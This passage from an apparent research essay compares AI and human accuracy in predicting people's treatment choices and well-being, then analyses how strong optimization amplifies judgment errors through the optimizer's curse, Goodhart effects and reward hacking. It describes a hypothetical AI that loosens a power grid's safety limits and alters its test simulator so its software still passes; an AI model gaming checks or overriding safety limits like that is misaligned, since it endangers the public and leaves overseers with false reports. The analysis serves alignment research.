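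Part of Earp and colleagues' latest reply to critics applies here, although they completed it before this paper appeared. They would compare the available methods on people who can still answer, including some close to losing that ability, and use the best one.

Marchegiani's proposal also has a weakness on such a comparison, because it leaves relatives to weigh the evidence. In the Wisconsin survey, husbands and wives had decades of evidence about each other, yet they would have been more accurate if they had always predicted "stop". A family that reads one striking message from ten years ago could easily give it too much weight.

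Evidence can also be only partly relevant. A patient may never have mentioned breathing machines but may have turned down risky operations, cared for a dying parent and complained about hospitals. None of these facts settles whether the patient would want a breathing machine, but together they might make one answer more likely, and a model could in principle learn how much weight to give each. The Singapore system avoids part of the problem by asking people directly about relevant situations. Someone with time to answer these questions could write down instructions for her doctors instead, but a predictor might extend her answers to situations her instructions don't cover.

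Marchegiani's argument is strongest as a point about respect. A prediction from group statistics can be right without reflecting any of the patient's reasons, and some people would not want their treatment to be based on strangers' preferences, however accurate the method.

Another critic, Sharadin, worries that a model's answer can depend on irrelevant details of the question, such as how politely it is worded. Abdel Haq and colleagues found a similar problem in an older model, GPT-4o. Swapping the order of two life stories changed its stated probability of choosing one of them by about 11 percentage points on average when it was at least 80% sure, and by about 28 points when it was less than 60% sure. Averaging its answers over different orders and wordings would reduce this error, but a single answer is least reliable for close decisions, when a family would most want help.

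### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

Models do worse at predicting how satisfied people are with their lives, especially outside rich countries. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction on a 10-point scale from a written profile that included income, health, education, work, country and some attitudes. The study compared these predictions with those of regressions, simple statistical formulas that add up the effect of each factor.

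| Method | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Regressions | 1.37 |
| GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.80 |

The fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, fell between the others. All four made their largest errors with people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or lower, the people a system meant to improve lives would most need to identify.

The comparison favoured the regressions, because the researchers had fitted them to other people's answers in the same survey but gave the language models none of those answers. All four language models were fairly small or are now old, and GPT-4o mini was the weakest of the models that Abdel Haq and colleagues tested. The researchers also did not ask anyone to guess a stranger's satisfaction from the same profiles. The study therefore shows that these models were a poor substitute for survey data, but it does not show that they were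 worse than people.

Their errors followed a pattern, though. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the models exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, much as healthy people often expect disabled people's lives to be worse than disabled people themselves report. Most of the models also overestimated the importance of education, and all four underestimated the importance of income and feeling free to run one's own life. The researchers think models pick up what people write about most. People often describe education as the way to a good life, although it has little direct connection with satisfaction among people with similar incomes, health and family situations.

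The models also underestimated differences between countries. Adjusted for individual circumstances, countries' average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models mostly predicted averages within half a point of the US level. They underestimated satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. Extra income goes with a much larger rise in satisfaction in poorer countries than in richer ones, but the models predicted almost the same rise in both. Errors were generally larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use, which probably supply less of the text that models learn from.

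Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested how models extend what they learn to new cases. They gave the models invented research in which one of two absurd factors, such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur as a companion, raised life satisfaction and the other lowered it. They then asked the models to predict the satisfaction of people whose situations lay between the two in meaning. GPT, Gemma and LLaMA gave intermediate predictions, while Claude's hardly moved. The researchers conclude that the models rely on similarities in wording instead of understanding. That seems too strong, since a person who knew only the two extremes might well make intermediate guesses too. But the results do show that a model's judgment of an unfamiliar situation can depend heavily on which familiar one its description resembles.

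Giving models findings from under-represented countries reduced their errors but did not remove them. If many services used the same model, people in those countries would all be subject to the same mistakes.

### Average preferences and individual people

AI has done best on choices between two clearly described options:

| Task | AI system | AI's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between life stories | GPT-5.4 (2026) | 66–68% | Another person's own choice: 61% |
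| Resuscitation wishes | Starke and colleagues' best model (2025) | 70.6% | Partners: about 58% |
| Cancer treatment choices of artificial patients | GPT-4 (2023) | About 70% | Relatives of real patients in other studies: 68% |
| Kidney choices of artificial patients | GPT-4 (2023) | 75.5–80.0% | No human predictions |
| Life satisfaction in 64 countries | Four smaller models | Average error of 1.57 points or more | Regressions: 1.37 points |

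Only the resuscitation study compared AI directly with people who knew the person they were judging, and the AI was more accurate. AI has therefore probably reached human-level accuracy in predicting common treatment choices. These studies do not show that it has done so in noticing what someone is feeling during a conversation, or in judging what would make a particular person's life go better.

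In the life-story study, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that someone who always knew the majority's true preference would predict people's answers correctly about 71% of the time. They estimate that someone who knew each person's own preference would be right about 85% of the time, with the remaining errors due only to people answering carelessly. The gap between these limits shows roughly how much there is to know about a person beyond what most people want. GPT-5.4's 68% is about 3 points below the first limit and 17 below the second, so a newer model could improve on it only slightly by learning more about the average American.

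Relatives often know less about the individual than they think, so a model can match their accuracy mainly by knowing what most people want. But a person who agrees with the majority on most things rarely agrees with it on everything. Suppose a system plans someone's life by making ten decisions, and on each one 80% of people want the same thing. If their preferences across decisions are unrelated, following the majority every time gives only about one person in nine everything they would have chosen.

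## What does strong selection do to a partly accurate judgment?

In the studies so far, people and AI systems judged options that researchers had picked in advance. An optimizer acts on the highest-scoring option from a long list. That option is not typical, so a judge's average accuracy across the list can be a poor guide to how good it is.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the daughter whose father had a stroke compares three care homes that would suit him equally well. She can't tell that they are equal, so she rates some too high and others too low, and she will usually pick one she has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which gave this effect its name, showed that it happens even if each rating is right on average. If the ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of the three is 0.85 points too high on average.

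The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated it for three options with equally spaced true values. With gaps of 1 point, someone who follows the ratings picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the chosen option by 0.54 points on average, not the 0.22 points first published. With gaps of 3 points, the figures are 98% and 0.07 points.

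The curse makes people too optimistic about their choice, but it doesn't mean they chose badly, as Gelman (2026) points out in a blog post. The daughter loses nothing by picking the home she rates highest, because all three are equally good. The winner's curse is mathematically similar. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and unreliable ones further. As with the Wisconsin couples' predictions, the best guess of an option's true value is r × s, where s is the option's estimate in standard deviations above average. When all the estimates are equally reliable, this correction doesn't change their order, so the daughter would choose the same home but expect less of it.

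The correction can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a doctor rates a familiar treatment at 1.5 and an experimental one at 2.5, and her estimates correlate with the truth at 0.9 for familiar treatments and 0.4 for experimental ones. If both kinds are equally good on average and vary equally, the corrected values are 1.35 and 1.0, so she should choose the familiar treatment. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a method of this kind at Meta and found that it removed more of the bias than existing methods did. But a judge who doesn't know which of her estimates are unreliable can't correct them properly.

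### When errors follow a bell curve

The favourable case for human-level judgment is one in which true values and scores follow a joint bell curve. An option's true value is then r times its score plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the score, with everything measured in standard deviations from the average. The remainder averages zero however high the score is. So for best-of-n,

expected gain = r × M(n),

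where M(n) is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. The gain is how much better the chosen option is than a random one.

M(n) grows slowly. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), it never exceeds √(2 ln n) and approaches that bound as n grows. The table gives the expected gain for four judges. The second column uses the weak correlation implied by the Wisconsin couples' predictions, and the third uses the 0.54 derived from relatives' 68% accuracy.

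| Options searched (n) | r = 0.30 | r = 0.54 | r = 0.90 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 2.26 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.63 | 4.38 | 4.86 |

A judge with r = 0.54 gets 54% of the possible gain, however long the list is. Searching more options always helps, and it can make up for poor judgment. With a million options, this judge does as well as a perfect judge would with about 140. The chance that the winner is worse than an average option also falls, from about 18% with 10 options to 2% with 1,000 and 0.1% with a million.

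Most of the top-scoring option's lead over the average is still error. If a score is the true value plus an unrelated error, the real share of that lead is r², or 29% for this judge. The top option out of 1,000 scores about 6 points above average, of which 1.75 points are real and 4.25 are error.

In this case, acting on human-level judgment is clearly better than not acting, so it meets the first of the three standards of safety. It does worse on the standard of small regret, because the gap between what people get and what they would have got if a perfect judge had chosen grows from 0.7 standard deviations with 10 options to 2.2 with a million.

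The r of 0.54 comes from comparing patients and may be too high for comparing one patient's options, but a lower r would only shrink the gain, not reverse it. The result depends much more on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

### When extreme errors are more common

Under a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the draws that exceed 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. An option with a very high score is therefore more likely to be both fairly good and fairly overrated than to have got that score through error alone.

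When a judge's errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, an option with an enormous score probably got it from a single enormous error. The errors are then distributed like people's fortunes, and the true values like their heights. Two strangers with a combined height of 4 metres are probably both tall, but if two strangers have a combined fortune of $100 million, probably only one of them is very rich.

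*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves how best-of-n behaves when there is a limit to how good an option can be and the errors are unrelated to true value. With bell-curve errors, the winner's average true value keeps rising towards the limit as the number of options grows. With Laplace errors, whose extremes become rarer at a steady rate, it rises to a plateau below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to that of a random option, so if a moderate search helps at all, there is a best number of options to search.

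These results depend on how much an extreme score reveals about true value. Suppose an option scores 100 and its true value is either 0 or 1, so the error is either 100 or 99. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of 100 is far less likely than one of 99, so the score is strong evidence that the true value is 1. If errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, the two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is hardly any evidence.

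Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar split for AI systems trained to maximize a learned reward. Developers often add a penalty that keeps such a system close to its original behaviour. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the system achieve as much real value as one likes. With heavy-tailed errors, some behaviours earn an arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the original system provided. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the result is no worse than not optimizing at all. The reward models they examined (AI systems that score other systems' answers) had tails consistent with light-tailed errors. But heavy tails are common in the real world, so they warn that future sources of reward could have them.

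With heavy-tailed errors, even very accurate judges can support only modest selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied errors that follow a power law, under which an error twice as large is rarer by a fixed factor. They estimate that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of the options than √(1/r² − 1):

| Correlation (r) | Smallest share worth selecting |
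|---|---|
| 0.9 | Top 49% |
| 0.99 | Top 14% |
| 0.99995 | Top 1% |

The estimate assumes small errors, so it gives no sensible answer for a correlation of 0.54. It also marks roughly where further selection starts to reduce the benefit, and the selected options are still better than random ones there.

Heavy tails help when the true values have them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if a few options are vastly better than the rest and the judge's errors are less extreme, the score becomes an excellent guide to value among the highest-scoring options. This might be true of a search for a profitable company or a new drug. It seems less likely for one person's well-being, which probably can't be a thousand times better than usual, although a judge can still make very large mistakes about it.

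An optimizer's early success doesn't show which case applies. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 options with several kinds of heavy-tailed error. When the tails were very heavy, the true value of the top-rated option rose and then fell as the number of options grew to 512. When the tails were only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, the true value was still rising at 512, although their theorem implies that it must eventually fall. A higher correlation between ratings and true value delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it.

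### When errors depend on how good the option is

So far the errors have had nothing to do with how good an option is, and the worst long-run result was to do no better than a random choice. Real errors are unlikely to be so well behaved, because an option can be hard to judge for the same reason that it is bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore dropped this assumption. They distinguish four results of selecting ever higher scores:

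| Goodhart effect | What happens as selection gets stronger |
|---|---|
| None | Scores still track true value among the top options, and true value rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Scores stop tracking true value among the top options, but true value still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Average true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Average true value falls to its minimum |

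El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more loosely, for any case in which further selection does harm.

Strong selection does little harm in the bell-curve case. A judge with an overall correlation of 0.54 has a correlation of only about 0.20 among the top 1% of options, and about 0.14 among the top 0.01%. The judge can hardly tell these top options apart, but they are all much better than average, so it doesn't matter much which one the judge picks.

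Majka and El-Mhamdi found that this remains true when errors and true values are related, if they still follow a joint bell curve. They assume that true values vary more than errors do, which isn't true of a judge with r = 0.54 whose errors are unrelated to true value. But their formula works without that assumption as long as the judge's scores correlate positively with true value, as human-level judgments do.

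When errors and true values don't follow a joint bell curve, the relation between them can make selection disastrous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst options, so selecting higher scores drives the average true value down to its minimum. Lighter tails make the average fall faster in this example, so the weight of the tails alone does not predict how badly a search will go.

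Gui and colleagues show that strong selection can fail even without heavy-tailed errors. If the errors at each level of true value follow a bell curve, but the curve is widest for bad options, a long enough search will select bad options. In one of their simulations, a judge who ranked about 83% of pairs correctly still made worse choices once the search grew long enough.

A correlation reveals little of this danger, as a made-up case shows. One judge has an r of 0.54 and makes normally distributed errors about every option. A second judge is identical except on one option in a thousand. These rare options are all bad, 3 standard deviations below average, and the second judge has little idea how good they are, so the errors about them have a standard deviation of 6. They are so rare that the second judge's correlation still rounds to 0.54. The table gives the average true value of the option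 that each judge would choose.

| Options searched (n) | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.4 | −2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 | −3.0 |

A list of 10 rarely contains a bad option of this kind. A list of a million contains about a thousand, and the one the second judge overrates most ranks above every ordinary option. If the rare options were unusually good instead, the same large errors would lead the search to them. The outcome therefore depends on both the size of the errors and which options they affect.

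Checking the typical size of errors at each level of true value wouldn't rule out such a failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level, so the judge seems equally reliable about good and bad options. The only difference is that the most extreme errors are more common for worse options, so as selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

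El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose stated wishes drift towards whatever he has already seen. The score they used to choose between versions underestimated this drift, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Out of 100,000 versions, the one with the highest score gave the user a satisfaction of 986, while the best version would have given him 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real systems.

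### What a correlation can guarantee

If r is the only thing anyone knows about a judge, how much improvement can they count on? Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the answer. They build on *Correlated Proxies* (2024), in which Laidlaw and colleagues defined a proxy by its correlation with the real goal on the reference behaviour, the ordinary range of options. In standard deviations of true value, their theorem is

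gain ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

The gain is the average true value of the options the optimizer picks, minus the average under the reference behaviour. The correlation between scores and true values under the reference behaviour is r. The average score of the options the optimizer picks is m, with scores scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference behaviour.

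The remaining symbol, χ² (chi-squared), measures how far the optimizer departs from the reference behaviour. For each option, let L be the probability that the optimizer picks it divided by its probability under the reference behaviour. χ² is the average of (L − 1)² over options drawn from the reference behaviour. If the optimizer does exactly what people ordinarily do, L is 1 for every option and χ² is 0.

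The theorem covers only options that sometimes occur under the reference behaviour. If an option never does, the correlation puts no limit on how bad it could be.

For best-of-n, an option that scores higher than a fraction u of all options has L = n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging (L − 1)² over all values of u gives

χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

If the scores follow a bell curve, m is the same M(n) as before. The right-hand side of the theorem is then zero or more only while

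M(n)² ≥ (1 − r²) × χ².

With n = 5, M(n)² is 1.35 and χ² is 1.78. For r = 0.54, the right-hand side of this condition is 0.71 × 1.78, or 1.26, so the guarantee still holds for five options. With n = 6, the left-hand side is 1.606 and the right-hand side is 1.610, so the guarantee no longer holds. For r = 0.42, the average agreement between informants and people's own ratings of their well-being, it holds only up to n = 4. Even for r = 0.9, it holds only up to about n = 57.

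The next table compares this guarantee with the bell-curve forecast for a judge with r = 0.54.

| Options searched (n) | Gain if errors follow a bell curve | Gain that r alone guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | −4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | −16.9 |

A judgment's correlation with true well-being limits only its average squared error over all options, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy among the highest-scoring ones. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled options nearly always selects one from the top 1% of scores. Errors in that 1% can be very large without raising the overall average much, because so few options are involved.

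The last column shows the worst result the correlation allows, not a forecast. That result requires a particular pattern, derived by Liu, Sun and Zheng, in which options with the same score are worse the more the optimizer favours them over ordinary behaviour. There is no reason to expect ordinary mistakes to fit this pattern perfectly. The worst case also assumes that life can get 17 standard deviations worse than average, which may be impossible. By the same mathematics, the average result of best-of-1,000 could be as high as +20.4. A correlation of 0.54 is compatible with anything between those extremes, so it doesn't determine even whether selection improves or worsens well-being.

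A better search method can't remove the problem entirely. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured a judge's accuracy by its average squared error on the original system's answers. They proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a certain point, and proposed a more cautious method that doesn't. But they also found a limit on every method that relies on such a judge. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1, the judge's typical error is 0.1, and the aim is to do as well as someone who always picks from a favoured 1% of the options. In the worst case, any method falls short of that aim by at least 0.25.

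In the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if the optimizer's capabilities are limited enough, even a little information can, under mild conditions, make things better than they are now. The table above shows a similar pattern, with the largest guaranteed gain when the judge chooses from just three options.

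### Proxies that are safe under any optimization

Some researchers have asked for a stricter guarantee that raising the score can never make things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if no course of action scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the real goal, though ties are allowed.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned. Leaving rooms out is harmless here as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single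 room the owner included.

This tolerance disappears once the system can also choose at random between courses of action. Suppose a patient and a judge agree on the best and the worst of three treatments. For the patient, the third is as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of the best treatment and a 40% chance of the worst. The judge thinks it is as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of the best. If the lottery on offer has a 70% chance of the best, the patient would be better off with the lottery than with the third treatment, but the judge prefers the treatment. They avoid such conflicts only if their percentages match for every option, in which case they rank all treatments and lotteries identically.

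Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for any range of behaviour that leaves a system free to adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction. On such a range, an unhackable proxy either ranks all courses of action as the real goal does or scores them all equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the result to mistaken predictions of what actions lead to. A system that knew exactly what the father valued could still rank his treatments wrongly if it mispredicted their effects.

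Human-level judgment falls far short of this standard, since relatives get about a third of patients' choices wrong. But the standard is extremely demanding, because a single misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is trivial or no search would ever find the pair. Skalse and colleagues call the standard "arguably too strict" and note that, with some care, developers have usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

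Gui and colleagues' tests on real AI systems suggest that failures are uncommon in short searches. Each of 13 reward models chose from up to 32 answers per question on five kinds of task with checkable answers. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. A model's overall accuracy at ranking answers was almost as good as a direct check of its top-scoring answers at predicting where a shorter search would be better.

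But short tests can't establish that a long search is safe. Suppose a judge's scores are misleading only for the top one in 100,000 options. Gui and colleagues prove a bound which implies that this flaw can change the average result by at most 0.1% of the range of true values when the judge picks the best of 100 options. When the judge picks from 100,000 options, the flaw can change the average result by up to 63% of the range. So accuracy on ordinary cases can't tell us whether human-level judgment is good enough for a powerful optimizer. That depends on which options the judge overrates most and how bad those options are.

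## Which errors get worse as the search widens?

Some errors people make in judging someone else's well-being do about as much damage in a search of a million options as in a choice between two. Others hardly matter in ordinary life but become more harmful as the search widens, and do great harm once it is wide enough. People make this second kind of error when they badly misjudge a rare option, overlook something that matters to the person, or misjudge a situation unlike any they know.

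### Rare, gross misjudgments

The surrogates in the stroke-drug study scored 96% but missed most of the patients who would have refused. Someone who judges options can likewise score well overall but fail in rare cases.

Suppose a judge's scores correlate with true value at 0.95 on ordinary options, far above the 0.54 derived for relatives. One option in 10,000 is an exception that scores 6 standard deviations above average but has a true value 10 standard deviations below average. It might be a drug that keeps a patient calm and smiling while he is in pain that he can't express. Because such options are so rare, they lower the judge's overall correlation only to about 0.94.

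The chance that a list of n randomly drawn options contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

A search that meets one almost always picks it, because only about one ordinary option in a billion scores above 6.

| Options searched (n) | Chance of meeting a disastrous option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.8 |
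| 10,000 | 63% | −5.0 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | −10.0 |

Even scoring every ordinary option perfectly wouldn't help, because the search would be just as likely to include a disastrous option. A search of ten billion options would be safe again, since it would almost certainly include an ordinary option that scores above 6. The danger depends on how a disastrous option's score compares with the best ordinary scores on the list.

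Testing could reveal the flaw, but only on a large scale. If one option in 10,000 were disastrous, researchers would have to check about 30,000 random options for a 95% chance of finding one. The review of surrogate studies by Shalowitz and colleagues covered only 151 scenarios. At the same rate, a random sample of that size would include a disastrous scenario about 1.5% of the time.

Cross and colleagues prove that making such a test stricter can never rule the problem out. In one version of their model, the world can vary continuously, and an AI passes if its values rarely differ from people's by more than a set tolerance. However small the tolerance, and however rare the larger differences must be, some value function passes and still leads a strong enough optimizer to the worst possible state. They construct one by adding a thin spike of approval at that state to human values. They acknowledge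 that such a function is not very natural and that their proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Human mistakes are probably broader than this. Someone who misjudges one sedative will probably misjudge similar ones too, which makes the mistake easier to find.

Having many excellent options also gives some protection when the scale has a maximum, because a disaster can't score higher than a perfect state that is rated correctly. Cross and colleagues' simplest model has a finite number of states and a scale from 0 to 1. If people consider none of 1,000 states perfect, misjudging a single state is enough for catastrophe. If they consider 200 perfect, every optimizer is certain to choose the worst state only if the AI underrates all 200 and overrates the worst. With fewer mistakes, the worst state might only tie with perfect ones, though an optimizer could still pick it.

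Of the human errors described earlier, the empathy gap for pain seems most likely to cause a gross misjudgment. But experiments on empathy gaps mostly used mild discomforts, so they don't show how wrong people can be about the worst states.

### Something the judge leaves out

Focalism, which distorts people's forecasts of their own feelings, can also distort their choices for others. A daughter choosing a care home may think about her father's comfort and forget that he likes to choose when to get up. If she is choosing among three ordinary homes, this may not matter much, because comfortable homes often let residents decide such things. But a system that scored only his comfort would take away his choices whenever that made him even slightly more comfortable.

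*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyzes this kind of omission. In its model, a person values several things, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another. A system is scored on only some of these things, and it keeps changing the world to raise that score as far as resources allow.

If this process settles, everything the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level. The supplement *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020) proves this. If the father still had some autonomy at the end, taking away a little more would free some staff time, which the system could spend on his comfort. His comfort score would rise, so the process could not yet have settled.

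Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines the model with a simple example about happiness and beauty, which works equally well for comfort and autonomy. The father's well-being is the sum of the two. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that

2^comfort + 2^autonomy ≤ 20.

Each extra point of comfort or autonomy therefore uses twice as many resources as the point before. Suppose his comfort starts at 1 and his autonomy at 3, which together use only half the resources, and the system uses the spare half first.

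| Stage | Comfort | Autonomy | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Spare resources all spent on comfort | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Some autonomy given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Highest possible comfort | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best possible well-being is 6.64, with comfort and autonomy both at 3.32, so the system almost reaches the maximum before it starts to do harm. Gaining the last quarter of a point of comfort lowers autonomy by two points. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this as the general pattern, in which optimization gives up arbitrarily large amounts of what the score omits for arbitrarily small gains in the score.

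Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall when they simulated a system that recommends online content. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the score included only two of these. Whichever two it included, the total across all four eventually fell below its starting level.

The father, by contrast, ends up slightly better off than he started, at 4.25 instead of 4. This illustrates one of Neth's objections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimization eventually makes things arbitrarily bad, but only if something the score omits can fall low enough. If autonomy could fall to −5, say because staff could restrain the father, his well-being would end at about −0.7. A rule against restraint would keep autonomy from falling that far, even if the score still omitted autonomy.

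The result also depends on the trade-offs. In another of Neth's examples, two things can always be traded one for one. Only the first counts toward the score, and it always matters twice as much as the second. Giving up the second is then the right choice, so the system does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases by assuming that if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. Neth replies that this assumption also excludes any measure of well-being with a limit to how bad life can get, even though optimization can do harm on those measures too. So the assumption doesn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones very well.

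In real life, some good things also support each other. Pain relief makes a man more comfortable and may let him get out of bed and go where he likes, so a system that scored only his comfort could increase his autonomy by accident. The model mostly leaves out such links. They probably protect people better from weak optimizers than from strong ones, because a long search is more likely to find an unusual option that increases comfort but reduces autonomy, such as sedation.

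Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine what happens when they relax two other assumptions:

- **The system may change anything.** If it must leave everything the score omits as it was, any rise in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. The father would keep his autonomy at 3 and reach a well-being of 6.58. But this requires someone to identify what the score omits, or a system that can avoid affecting things nobody has listed.
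- **The score never changes.** People could watch the results and revise the score or switch the system off. If the system might waste resources, however, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, people can make sure that things improve by always counting whatever currently adds most to their well-being for the resources it uses.

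A score that counts everything that matters can still lead to bad choices if it gives things the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues imagine a system that runs a restaurant and is scored on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. They prove that some set of wrong trade-offs can lead an optimizer to whichever efficient option people like least, where an option is efficient if nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

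The proof doesn't establish how wrong the weights must be, and moderate mistakes can do little harm. If the system gave the father's autonomy a quarter of its true weight, it would choose a comfort of 4 and an autonomy of 2, for a well-being of 6 out of a possible 6.64. GPT-5.4's mistake about length of life was proportionally smaller, since it valued a longer life at a little over twice what people did. In this example, leaving autonomy out entirely does far more harm than undervaluing it. But where the trade-off between two things is a straight line, even a small mistake in the weights can make the system give up one of them completely.

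A more capable system may also have more things it can neglect. Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that, under a few general assumptions, an optimized AI puts too little effort into whatever its evaluators don't check. They argue that the share of things evaluators can check falls towards zero as an AI gains tools, because tools can be combined. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

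Omissions like these are easy to find in research on patients' wishes. The simulated cancer patients in Cheng and colleagues' study cared only about survival, side effects and cost. A system that searched for treatments using the same three factors would have no reason to preserve a patient's ability to think clearly, unless its designers had counted confusion as a side effect. People can often correct their own omissions. If the daughter saw a plan under which her father never left his room, she would probably notice the problem, but a fixed score would not change.

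### Lives nobody has lived

Researchers have tested human judgment on fairly ordinary lives, such as those of dating couples, hospital patients and people who have lost a job. An optimizer might propose a life that no one has ever led. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's original remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Using a regularity for control can change the conditions under which people observed it.

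*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a utility company that asks an AI to manage its power grid's software, and scores it on the number of outages and the software's performance in simulated tests. Most outages happen because the grid shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Few outages were a good sign while the original limits were in place, but now they could precede a catastrophic blackout.

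In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. On this view, it is safe to optimize for a judge's ratings as long as the judge is roughly right about every option. The danger comes from judges who are accurate in some situations but wildly wrong in others.

Half of this argument follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge is never wrong by more than half a point about anything. At worst, the judge underrates the best option by half a point and overrates another by half a point, so the chosen option is at most one point worse than the best. This is true whether the list has ten options or ten billion. More generally,

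loss ≤ (how much the judge underrates the best option) + (how much the judge overrates the chosen option).

Mistakes about the other options do no harm. Wentworth accepts a similar exception, that the judge can be further off about options that the judge and the person both consider very bad.

Eli Tyre, the other participant in the dialogue, offers a counterexample. At 20, he decided to maximize the number of pages he read each day, and began to choose lighter books. Page count was a poor guide to what he cared about, even in ordinary cases, because it left out what he got from each page, much as a comfort score leaves out autonomy. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, because page count was never roughly right about every book, but it does show that a measure can fail even when the options are familiar.

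The judge who was wrong about one option in 10,000 is a harder case. That judge overrates the disastrous options by 16 points, so the arithmetic gives no protection. In a search of 100,000 options, the chosen one is typically over 14 points worse than the best. Yet these options do occur in the ordinary range, though rarely, so the example fits Wentworth's claim only if "generalization" covers every option that the tests happened to miss, even ordinary ones. Testing enough ordinary options will eventually expose a rare error among them, but it can't expose an error about a kind of life that never occurs in that range.

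It isn't always necessary to judge every option accurately, either. In the previous section's bell-curve case, the errors have no upper limit, but a longer search still finds better options.

Tyre suggests that an AI might learn every feature that matters if it were given enough examples. He imagines giving it a trillion descriptions of happy moments, such as picnics, camping trips and reading on a rainy day, along with similar moments that were not happy. He then considers two strange futures, one where happy people exist as computer simulations that have real experiences, and another where human figures go through the motions of having fun but feel nothing. Tyre could accept the first but would be horrified by the second.

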